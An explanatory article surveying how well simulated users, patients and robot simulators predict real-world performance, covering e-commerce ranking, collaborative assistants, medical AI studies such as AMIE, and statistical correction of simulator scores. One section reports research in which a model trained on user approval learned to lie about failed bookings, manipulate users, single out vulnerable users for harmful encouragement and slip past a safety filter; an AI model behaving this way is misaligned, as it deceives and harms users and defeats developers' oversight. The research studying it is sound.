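Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, tested their policy on real customers. The policy ranked products in the search engine of Taobao, one of the largest online shopping platforms, by choosing a list of numbers that determined the order. The shopper then bought something, turned the page or left, and a purchase earned the policy a reward of 1. The team trained simulated shoppers on about 400 million records. A second network was trained to distinguish simulated behaviour from real behaviour, and the simulated shoppers were rewarded when it classified their behaviour as real.

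A policy could do well with these shoppers and badly on the real site, especially if its actions differed greatly from those in the records. Most recorded actions had a small *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squared numbers. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

training reward = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)),

where r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the action's norm, μ is the largest norm that goes unpenalised, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With their settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an action with a norm of 1.01 earns half the usual reward. This is a cruder safeguard than MOPO's penalty for uncertain predictions, since an action can be small and still differ from the recorded ones. It did help on the real site, where the policy trained with the penalty sold more than the one trained without it.

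In live tests, shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages ranked by the policy trained with simulated shoppers, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies learned directly from the records. Revenue was more than 2% higher.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the simulator doesn't represent specific products and that the search engine's actions don't affect what the shopper does in the next round. A policy trained in it would have trouble learning how one page of results changes what a shopper looks for next. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation policy on simulated engagement, but tests it on public datasets instead of live customers.

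### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

A judge that scores one reply at a time tends to prefer a complete answer to a question, even when the answer rests on a guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each reply by what happened afterwards. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user for the next few turns, and the reward was the average over several such continuations of

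task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

Task success compares the result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The second term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, without asking whether the user wants this. The trained model first asks what the user wants. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply rates the code higher, but the multi-turn reward is higher for the question because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

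Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model. They took longest when the untrained model was instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over".

The trained assistant also sometimes asked too many questions. One participant had to repeat information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. The study is good evidence that the whole method helps people write, but it doesn't isolate the simulated user's contribution, because every trained assistant was trained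 with the same one.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the simulated user by training copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm but different simulated users. One was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to ChatGPT, much like UserLM.

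They tested the assistants with a new simulated user trained on later conversations, and on WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, where other judge models checked each reply against a list of requirements. Finally, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the new simulated user | Requirements met on WildBench | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
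|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user built from real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. Cross-simulator testing correctly ranked the other trained assistant first, but it also showed a 12-point improvement for the role-play-trained assistant that people didn't notice. This may be because the same two models scored the conversations in training and in this test. An assistant that has learned to get high scores from particular judges can keep getting them when the simulated user changes. The requests were also more varied than the writing tasks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

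Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Starting from a real user's first message raised the WildBench result from 53.6% to 56.6%, and giving the user varied personalities raised it to 57.7%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant further gain, but a larger model trained on real messages did, reaching 64.8%. The advantage of real messages was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where the assistant's problem-solving skill probably matters more than how it deals with the user.

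CollabLLM's simulated user was also a role-playing model, yet people preferred the resulting assistant. Wu and colleagues told the simulated user to copy the style of the user's earlier messages, used a larger assistant, and rewarded correct results and short conversations. Any of these choices could explain the difference in results. Role-playing users can therefore help with training, but a higher score from one is weak evidence that the assistant has improved.

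### Users who hold information back

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) varied the simulated customers in τ²-bench's retail and airline domains. A search program wrote and revised the customers' instructions, keeping those that made the customers resemble the real participants in Zhou and colleagues' study and cover the range of those participants' behaviour. Some of these instructions told the customer to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time.

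The researchers then trained two agents to imitate successful conversations. One learned only from conversations with the standard simulated customer, and the other from a mixture that included conversations with the new simulated customers. Thirty-six people tested both agents in 239 live chats without knowing which was which.

| Result with people | Standard customers | Varied customers added |
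|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The second agent took longer but made fewer unwanted changes, which is consistent with its being used to waiting for information. If the chats were split about evenly between the agents, the difference in completed tasks has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so it could be due to chance. Both agents failed most of the tasks.

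A simulated customer who withholds information must still be able to provide it, or the agent can only learn that some tasks can't be completed. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), simulated customers digress, lose patience, send incomplete messages and ask for services that don't exist, but they still provide everything the agent needs for the task. Leading agents did markedly worse with these customers than with cooperative ones.

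Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, applied the same rule when they trained a simulated user on human conversations and 13 difficult habits, such as changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. An agent trained with this simulated user averaged 29.5 across eight types of task, compared with 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The first agent did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. Neither agent was tested with people, and Suh and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for such a test before treating the gain as real.

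### When a thumbs-up is the reward

A realistic simulated user can still teach an agent the wrong thing if the reward is that user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the safety-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the agent tried to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

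In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of these urges. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the agent learned to recognise its members and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

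A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 30% of vulnerable users and 90% of other users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of other users.

| Policy | Average approval when 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 88.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 90.0% |

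The agent scores highest when it treats the groups differently, so training favours this once the agent can tell them apart. The gain is only 1.2 points, so a developer looking at average approval would hardly notice the change. In the 2% case, standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either, since the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Its scores on the flattery and toxicity tests improved, however, so it looked safer than it was. For the second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The booking agent stopped lying about bookings and instead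 learned to discourage users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

These experiments can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, because the researchers built that tendency into the simulated ones. The researchers acknowledge that one of their settings, in which the agent nudges users towards harmful choices, is unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly because doing so could be unethical. Still, if some real users reward harmful replies and give signs of this that the agent can detect, training on approval gives the agent a reason to single them out. A more faithful simulator would not remove that incentive, since it would reproduce those users too.

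### Outcomes instead of approval

Simulated users also rate agents more highly than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's overall performance were higher by 18% of the scale. Rewards can instead be based on outcomes, which don't depend on the simulated user's opinion. Shi and colleagues rewarded purchases, which the real site could count in the same way, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trained only on conversations in which the agent had completed the task. Checking the airline's records would have exposed the booking agent's lie.

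The check would also have to reward an honest report that the booking failed. If it counted only completed bookings, an agent would earn zero whether it reported the failure, lied about it or discouraged the user. Zhang and colleagues' CM2 replaces a single overall rating with a list of yes-or-no questions, each tied to evidence in the record, and one question could be whether the agent reported the error. CM2 raised an agent's score on τ²-bench by 8 points over imitation alone, but no people tested that agent.

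No study described here compares outcome and approval rewards with the same simulated users and then tests both agents on people, so the case for outcome rewards rests mostly on the failures of approval rewards. Outcome rewards can also mislead. For example, Taobao's reward for a purchase was the same whether or not the shopper later regretted it.

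## Do results with simulated patients and patient actors hold for real patients?

Developers can test a medical AI system on written cases, simulated patients, standardized patients or real patients. Written cases are the cheapest and give the system all the facts at once. A simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient and answers questions. A standardized patient is a person trained to act out a case the same way each time. Real patients are the most expensive to include and the only ones the system could harm, so developers usually start with the other options.

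| Test | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | Medical knowledge and reasoning | Finding out the facts |
| Simulated patient | Asking for the facts | Human memory, speech and judgement |
| Standardized patient | A conversation with a person | Real illness, worry and consequences |
| Real patient | All of these | A correct answer known in advance |

Some studies also use people with no training in playing a patient, who imagine having the symptoms in a written case. They still have to work out what to tell the system and what to make of its advice, as a patient would.

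### Building a simulated patient

A simulated patient usually has a case record, rules about what to disclose, and a persona. For *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners (GPs). They used a language model to sort each record into fields such as symptoms, medical history and test results, and they removed the diagnosis and treatment. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays the patient.

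The average record contains 4.9 symptoms, but the patient's main complaint includes only 2.2 of them, so the agent has to ask about the rest. It can also examine the patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist or hospital. The results of examinations and tests come directly from the record. If the agent orders a test that the real patient never had, it learns only that the result is unavailable.

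The persona combines one of six personalities, such as impatient or distrustful, with three levels of language skill, good or poor recall, and three levels of confusion. That makes 108 possible personas for each record. A confused patient with poor recall may not mention an important part of the history until the agent asks a more specific question.

*Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no real patient records. Its program chooses a disease, draws the patient's age, circumstances and habits at realistic rates, and then generates matching symptoms and test results. During the conversation, a checking program compares each draft reply with the generated record and the patient's earlier replies. It rejects replies that contradict either, and saves new details so that the simulated patient can repeat them later.

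A new detail can be misleading even if it doesn't contradict the patient's record. For example, if the record doesn't mention travel, a simulated patient could invent a recent trip to the tropics. The checking program would have no basis for rejecting this detail, which would give the agent a reason to suspect malaria.

### What a check against the record can miss

Chen and colleagues asked two senior physicians to review 32 conversations, two from each of the 16 models they had tested as doctors. One conversation in each pair used a standard persona and the other a difficult one.

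| Question for the physicians | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is the information in this reply consistent with the record? | 96.9% of replies |
| Could a real patient have said this? | 93.8% of replies |
| Does the patient's behaviour fit the persona? | 87.5% of conversations |

The two physicians agreed closely, and the results suggest that the simulated patient rarely invents symptoms. But errors add up over a conversation. If the patient replies four times and errors are independent, about 12% of conversations (1 − 0.969⁴) contain at least one reply that conflicts with the record or goes beyond it.

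A simulated patient can also be consistent with the record without behaving like a real one. A reply that leaves out an important symptom passes the consistency check if everything it includes is correct. The realism check covers only one reply at a time, so it can miss differences that appear across many patients. Suppose 40% of real patients with a sudden, severe headache forget to mention that it was sudden, while every simulated patient mentions it. Each simulated reply is true and plausible, but an agent tested on these patients never has to ask how the headache began. Finding this error would require comparing many simulated conversations with many real ones, and the physicians had only the written records.

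*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' replies in conversation with those of patient actors, not real patients. Ten models answered the clinicians' questions from transcripts of 21 consultations about breathing problems. The actors' replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o's averaged 11.8, but those of the least similar model averaged 89.7. All ten models kept closer to the question than the actors did, used a more varied vocabulary, and produced fewer fillers and hesitations.

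Such replies may be easier for an agent to use than those of a person who wanders off the subject and mentions the crucial symptom in passing. The experiment couldn't test this because the clinicians' questions were fixed in advance, regardless of the models' answers.

Other checks compare simulated patients with people even less like typical patients. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) chose GPT-4o as their simulated patient because its conversations were the most similar to those of three physicians playing patients. But physicians know which symptoms matter, so they may describe an illness very differently from most patients. Confused patients are especially hard to simulate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prompt* that written instructions alone can't reproduce different kinds and degrees of cognitive impairment. Their method alters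 the model's internal activity instead.

Simulated patients can still help reveal serious faults in an agent. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy (70.0%), but it tried to treat 67.2% of the patients it should have referred. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals (40.3%) but referred 71.8% of the patients whom a GP could have treated. These figures depend partly on local referral customs and on how the simulated patients behaved. They don't show how often either model would make the same mistakes with real patients.

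### 1,298 people and three models

The most direct test of simulated patients against people comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache on a night out. The scenarios also included details of the patient's life and medical history that were unrelated to the illness, so participants had to decide what was relevant.

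Participants had to choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others had listed the conditions a doctor should consider, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of these.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

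| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people using a model had named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

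### Where the information got lost

The transcripts show that communication failed in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

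Small omissions could have serious consequences. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

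Simulated patients seem to give up information more easily than people do. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, models' diagnostic accuracy fell by only 4.1 points on average when they had to ask simulated patients for their history instead of receiving it at the start. In Bean and colleagues' study, models' success at suggesting a relevant condition fell by more than 20 points when the information had to come from people. The studies used different models and cases, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that tests with simulated patients can understate how hard it is to get the facts from a person.

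### What the simulated participants predicted

Bean and colleagues ran 300 conversations with simulated participants, ten for each combination of model and scenario. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

The simulation reproduced some of the difficulty of using a model, since success at naming a condition fell from 94.9% to 60.7%. But it didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers measured this with a regression slope, which gives the average rise in people's success rate for each one-point rise in the simulated rate. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rates rose equally on average, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

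| Model that gave the advice | Slope for naming a condition | Slope for level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

Simulated rates of naming a condition did not usefully predict people's rates. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a weak relationship, but they do rule out a close match.

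The slopes for level of care are more ambiguous. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated participants chose correctly either every time or never, while people's choices varied. Suppose people choose correctly 60% of the time in the scenarios where simulated participants always do, and 25% of the time in those where simulated participants never do. The slope would be only 0.35, even though the simulation separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones perfectly. A low slope can therefore mean that the simulated results are too extreme, even if they put the scenarios in the right order.

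The study also can't show whether simulated participants would rank medical AI systems correctly, because it included only three models.

Bean and colleagues' simulated participants had a harder task than most simulated patients because they had to provide information and then decide which advice to accept. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the scenario directly, so it may have recognised correct suggestions even when told that it had no medical knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated patient only answers questions, and the score depends on what the agent decides. Such a test can't measure whether patients will understand or follow the agent's advice.

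### Would newer models or better simulations change the result?

Participants used the models between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues think newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

More medical knowledge alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the facts. A newer model could help more by asking how a headache began, or by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Current models may well be better at both, but only a new trial with people can show how much that helps.

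A better simulated participant might also have predicted people's results. Bean and colleagues' prompt, adapted from what they considered the best existing work, had only seven sentences and didn't ask the model to forget or overlook anything. Chen and colleagues' personas do include poor recall and confusion, but Zhou and colleagues found with simulated customers that adding human habits to a prompt doesn't reliably make a simulator more realistic. Bean and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against one simple kind of simulated participant, and anyone who claims a more detailed one is better needs to compare it with people.

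The participants weren't real patients either. They worked from written descriptions, like the people who played τ-bench's customers. They earned only £2.25 each. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less clearly if they are frightened or in pain. The control group was role-playing too, so the role-playing is a greater problem for estimating success rates among real patients than for comparing language models with ordinary searches.

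### From patient actors to a clinic

Patient actors don't all perform a case in the same way. In *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014), physicians reviewed videos from a licensing-related exam for doctors who had trained abroad. Actors playing the same case mostly said similar things, but their facial expressions differed significantly. One case involved a woman with an ectopic pregnancy and a swollen abdomen. The exam ran in parallel groups, and the physicians consistently saw the swelling in only one of the six groups they reviewed, though poor camera angles may have hidden it in others. Earlier research cited in the paper found that portrayals were 93.4% accurate overall, but only 79.4% accurate for physical examinations.

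Google tested AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis, by text chat, which avoids the problem of facial expressions. In a trial by Tu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), patient actors had text consultations with AMIE or with primary care physicians. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) report in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that AMIE matched or exceeded the physicians in diagnostic accuracy and conversation quality. But the physicians were at a disadvantage because they don't normally diagnose patients by text alone.

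The first test with real patients took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms and history, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live. The doctor who would see the patient then received the transcript and a summary.

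The watching physicians had to stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm, or if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 conversations. In three cases they spoke to the patient, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. The absence of stops is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

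Two of the patients didn't attend their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's medical records to determine the final diagnosis.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients |
|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 (75%) |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 (90%) |

Other physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the clinic's doctors without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. This may be partly because AMIE had no access to medical records and couldn't examine the patient, so it had to allow for more possibilities.

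### What the clinic study leaves open

The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient, which was one of the tasks in Bean and colleagues' scenarios. The study also excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem, and it required patients to have English as their main language and a computer for the chat. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

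The study also had no control group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it can't show how effective AMIE is compared with ordinary care.

The clinic's doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so the study didn't compare two independent sets of diagnoses. The doctors returned surveys for 60 patients and had read the transcript or summary in 44 of those cases. In 57% of the 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Without AMIE, their diagnoses might have been worse or the same.

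AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the final diagnoses used to grade it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis. If a doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion and entered it in the medical record, AMIE could get credit for a diagnosis it had helped to produce. The three doctors who reviewed the records didn't see AMIE's list, but the records could already reflect its suggestions. AMIE's accuracy tended to be somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, although the difference wasn't significant and those cases may have been easier. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, so this influence can't explain the whole result.

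### Why the two AMIE studies aren't a matched pair

AMIE matched or outperformed physicians in tests with patient actors, but only matched them in the clinic. This difference does not measure AMIE's sim-to-real gap, because much else changed besides the patients.

| | Trial with patient actors | Clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors with invented cases | Selected urgent care patients |
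| AMIE's underlying model | An older one | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| How doctors saw patients | Text chat | In person or by remote appointment |
| Extra help for doctors | None from AMIE | Medical records and AMIE's transcript, plus physical examinations in person |

A matched pair of studies would use the same version of AMIE and similar cases in both settings, and give the doctors the same information. Without that, the newer model could have hidden a drop in performance with real patients, or the doctors' extra information could have made AMIE look worse.

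Real patients generally rated AMIE lower than patient actors had in earlier studies, and trust was a particular weakness. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors may not be able to judge trustworthiness well, because they have no private medical information at stake. Physicians who read the clinic conversations rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns more highly than the patients did, so expert reviewers aren't a reliable substitute for real patients either.

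The clinic study had more encouraging results than Bean and colleagues' study, but the systems had different jobs. AMIE led the interview and asked for missing information, and a doctor made the final decision. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its advice, and they went wrong at both points. A system can therefore help prepare a patient for an appointment and still be a poor substitute for one. The studies also differed in their models and patients, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from having a doctor involved.

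A randomised trial could fill some of these gaps. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced one in partnership with the US healthcare provider Included Health, subject to ethical approval. It would recruit patients across the country and compare AI in remote appointments with standard care, so it would have the control group that the clinic study lacked and a wider range of patients. It wouldn't show how well results with patient actors predict results with real patients unless researchers also tested the same system with actors.

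### What exams with patient actors predict about doctors

Medical schools faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Many test students in an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which students move between short stations and do a different task at each, often with a patient actor. Schools want to know whether students who do well in the exam will also do well with real patients.

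Terry, Hing and colleagues (2017), in *Do coursework summative assessments predict clinical performance?*, reviewed 18 studies of students in medicine and other health professions, 15 of which included an OSCE. Exam scores explained between 1.4% and 39.7% of the variance in later performance, equivalent to correlations of 0.12 and 0.63. At the lowest correlation, an exam score is almost no help in predicting how a student will do later. Even the highest would leave many individual predictions wrong, though it could help a school identify students who need more support.

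Some of these studies didn't measure work with patients. Three compared a medical school's OSCE with a national licensing exam, and both exams used patient actors. The OSCE scores explained only 2.6% to 16% of the variance in licensing exam scores. The difference between actors and real patients can't account for this weak relationship.

One likely reason is chance. A student who sees only a few cases may happen to get familiar ones. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between students instead of luck, and low reliability weakens a correlation:

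observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the exam × reliability of the later measure).

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4, and the variance explained falls from 64% to 16%. Longer exams reduce the effect of luck, and the two studies with the strongest results used OSCEs with 18 and 35 stations. Most of the studies also left out students who had failed or dropped out, which can make the correlation look weaker than it is across all students.

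An AI system can be tested on thousands of cases, so its exam score needn't depend much on luck. Measures of later clinical performance are harder to improve. Terry and colleagues found 16 different ones in the 18 studies, many of them supervisors' ratings. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a poor measure of real work as well as a poor exam.

Doctors may also behave differently when they know they are being assessed. Medical educators distinguish what a doctor can show in a test from what the doctor does in daily practice. Terry and colleagues point to a strong argument that only an assessment the doctor doesn't know about can measure daily practice. Ratings by a supervisor who is watching don't meet that condition.

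Researchers can get closer to everyday practice with *unannounced standardized patients*, actors who attend ordinary appointments without revealing they are actors. Doctors agree to the visits in advance but don't know when they will happen. If a doctor asks about all the warning signs of a serious headache in an exam but skips half of them when the same case turns up in a busy clinic, the doctor has the skill but doesn't always use it. The actor and the case can be the same on both occasions, so a more realistic patient in the exam wouldn't have revealed the difference.

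The same method would suit AI systems that can recognise a test, because an actor could use the released product as any other patient would, with the same instructions and software around the model. The clinic study of AMIE had a related weakness: its patients knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have improved the ratings and probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

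## How can a simulator's scores be checked and corrected?

A few real trials can correct the average score from many simulated ones. The developer runs the same policy on the same cases in simulation and in reality, subtracts the average simulated score on those cases from the average real score, and adds the difference to the average from the many simulated trials.

### Correcting many runs with a few pairs

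Suppose a robot arm puts the cup on the shelf in 80% of 10,000 simulated attempts. The developer picks another 100 starting positions at random and runs the policy from each one twice, once in reality and once in the simulator. The difference for each pair is the real score minus the simulated score. It is −1 if only the simulated attempt succeeds, 1 if only the real one does, and 0 if the two agree. If the differences average −0.12, then

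corrected score = mean simulated score + mean difference on the pairs = 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

An average of the 100 real trials alone could be too high, because those trials might happen to include many easy positions. Suppose the arm succeeds in 72% of them in reality and 84% in the simulator. The simulator's usual success rate is 80%, so these positions were easier than average, and the correction lowers the estimate from 72% to 68%.

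This helps only if the simulator predicts individual attempts fairly well. The *standard error*, the typical size of an estimate's chance error, is √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 0.047, for the real trials alone. For the corrected score it is the square root of

(variance of the differences)/100 + (variance of the simulated scores)/10,000.

If real and simulated outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, they disagree in about 17 of 100 pairs and the standard error is about 0.039. If the correlation is 0.2, they disagree in about 32 pairs and the standard error is about 0.055, so the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. With these success rates, the correction helps only when the correlation is above about 0.43. These are correlations across one policy's attempts. Some robot studies find high correlations across different policies, but that doesn't guarantee a high correlation within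 one policy.

### Giving the simulator less weight

A weight w can limit the harm from a poor simulator:

corrected score = real mean + w × (simulated mean over the 10,000 runs − simulated mean on the pairs).

Setting w to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Statisticians call a simulated score used in this way a *control variate*. *Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea whenever a measurement is hard to collect but predictions of it are easy to produce, and *PPI++* (2023) added the adjustable weight.

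Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight for n pairs and k further simulated runs. It is k/(k + n) times the covariance of the real and simulated scores, divided by the variance of the simulated scores. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of real scores)/n × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation. The table shows the standard errors for the cup.

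| Correlation | Real trials alone | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.046 |

Even with unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved can't exceed ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. That limit is 36% for a correlation of 0.6 and 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

The developer has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, and a bad estimate can make the result worse than using real trials alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with practically unlimited simulated runs and scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) to improve on real trials alone. That is about 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error also makes the margin too small. In one test with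 20 labelled examples, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The paper proposes splitting the pairs in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. This raises the required correlation to 0.14 for 100 pairs.

The pairs must also be ones that weren't used to build or tune the simulator. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn against "double-dipping", or checking a predictor on the data used to build it. If engineers adjusted the simulated friction until it reproduced the 100 real attempts, the differences on those attempts would be too small, and so would the correction.

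### How many real trials does it save?

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses a method called SureSim to apply the correction to a robot arm that picks up objects. The researchers made 3D models of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from a single photograph of each. They paired real and simulated scores for 60 cases at a time and added hundreds of simulated objects from an existing library. Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested cars and a four-legged robot.

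| What the real tests measured | Correlation on the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, first policy: progress on the task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, second policy: progress on the task | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, second policy, easier starting positions only | −0.05 | None |
| Car: distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 83% (138 pairs matched 807 real samples) |
| Four-legged robot: error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |

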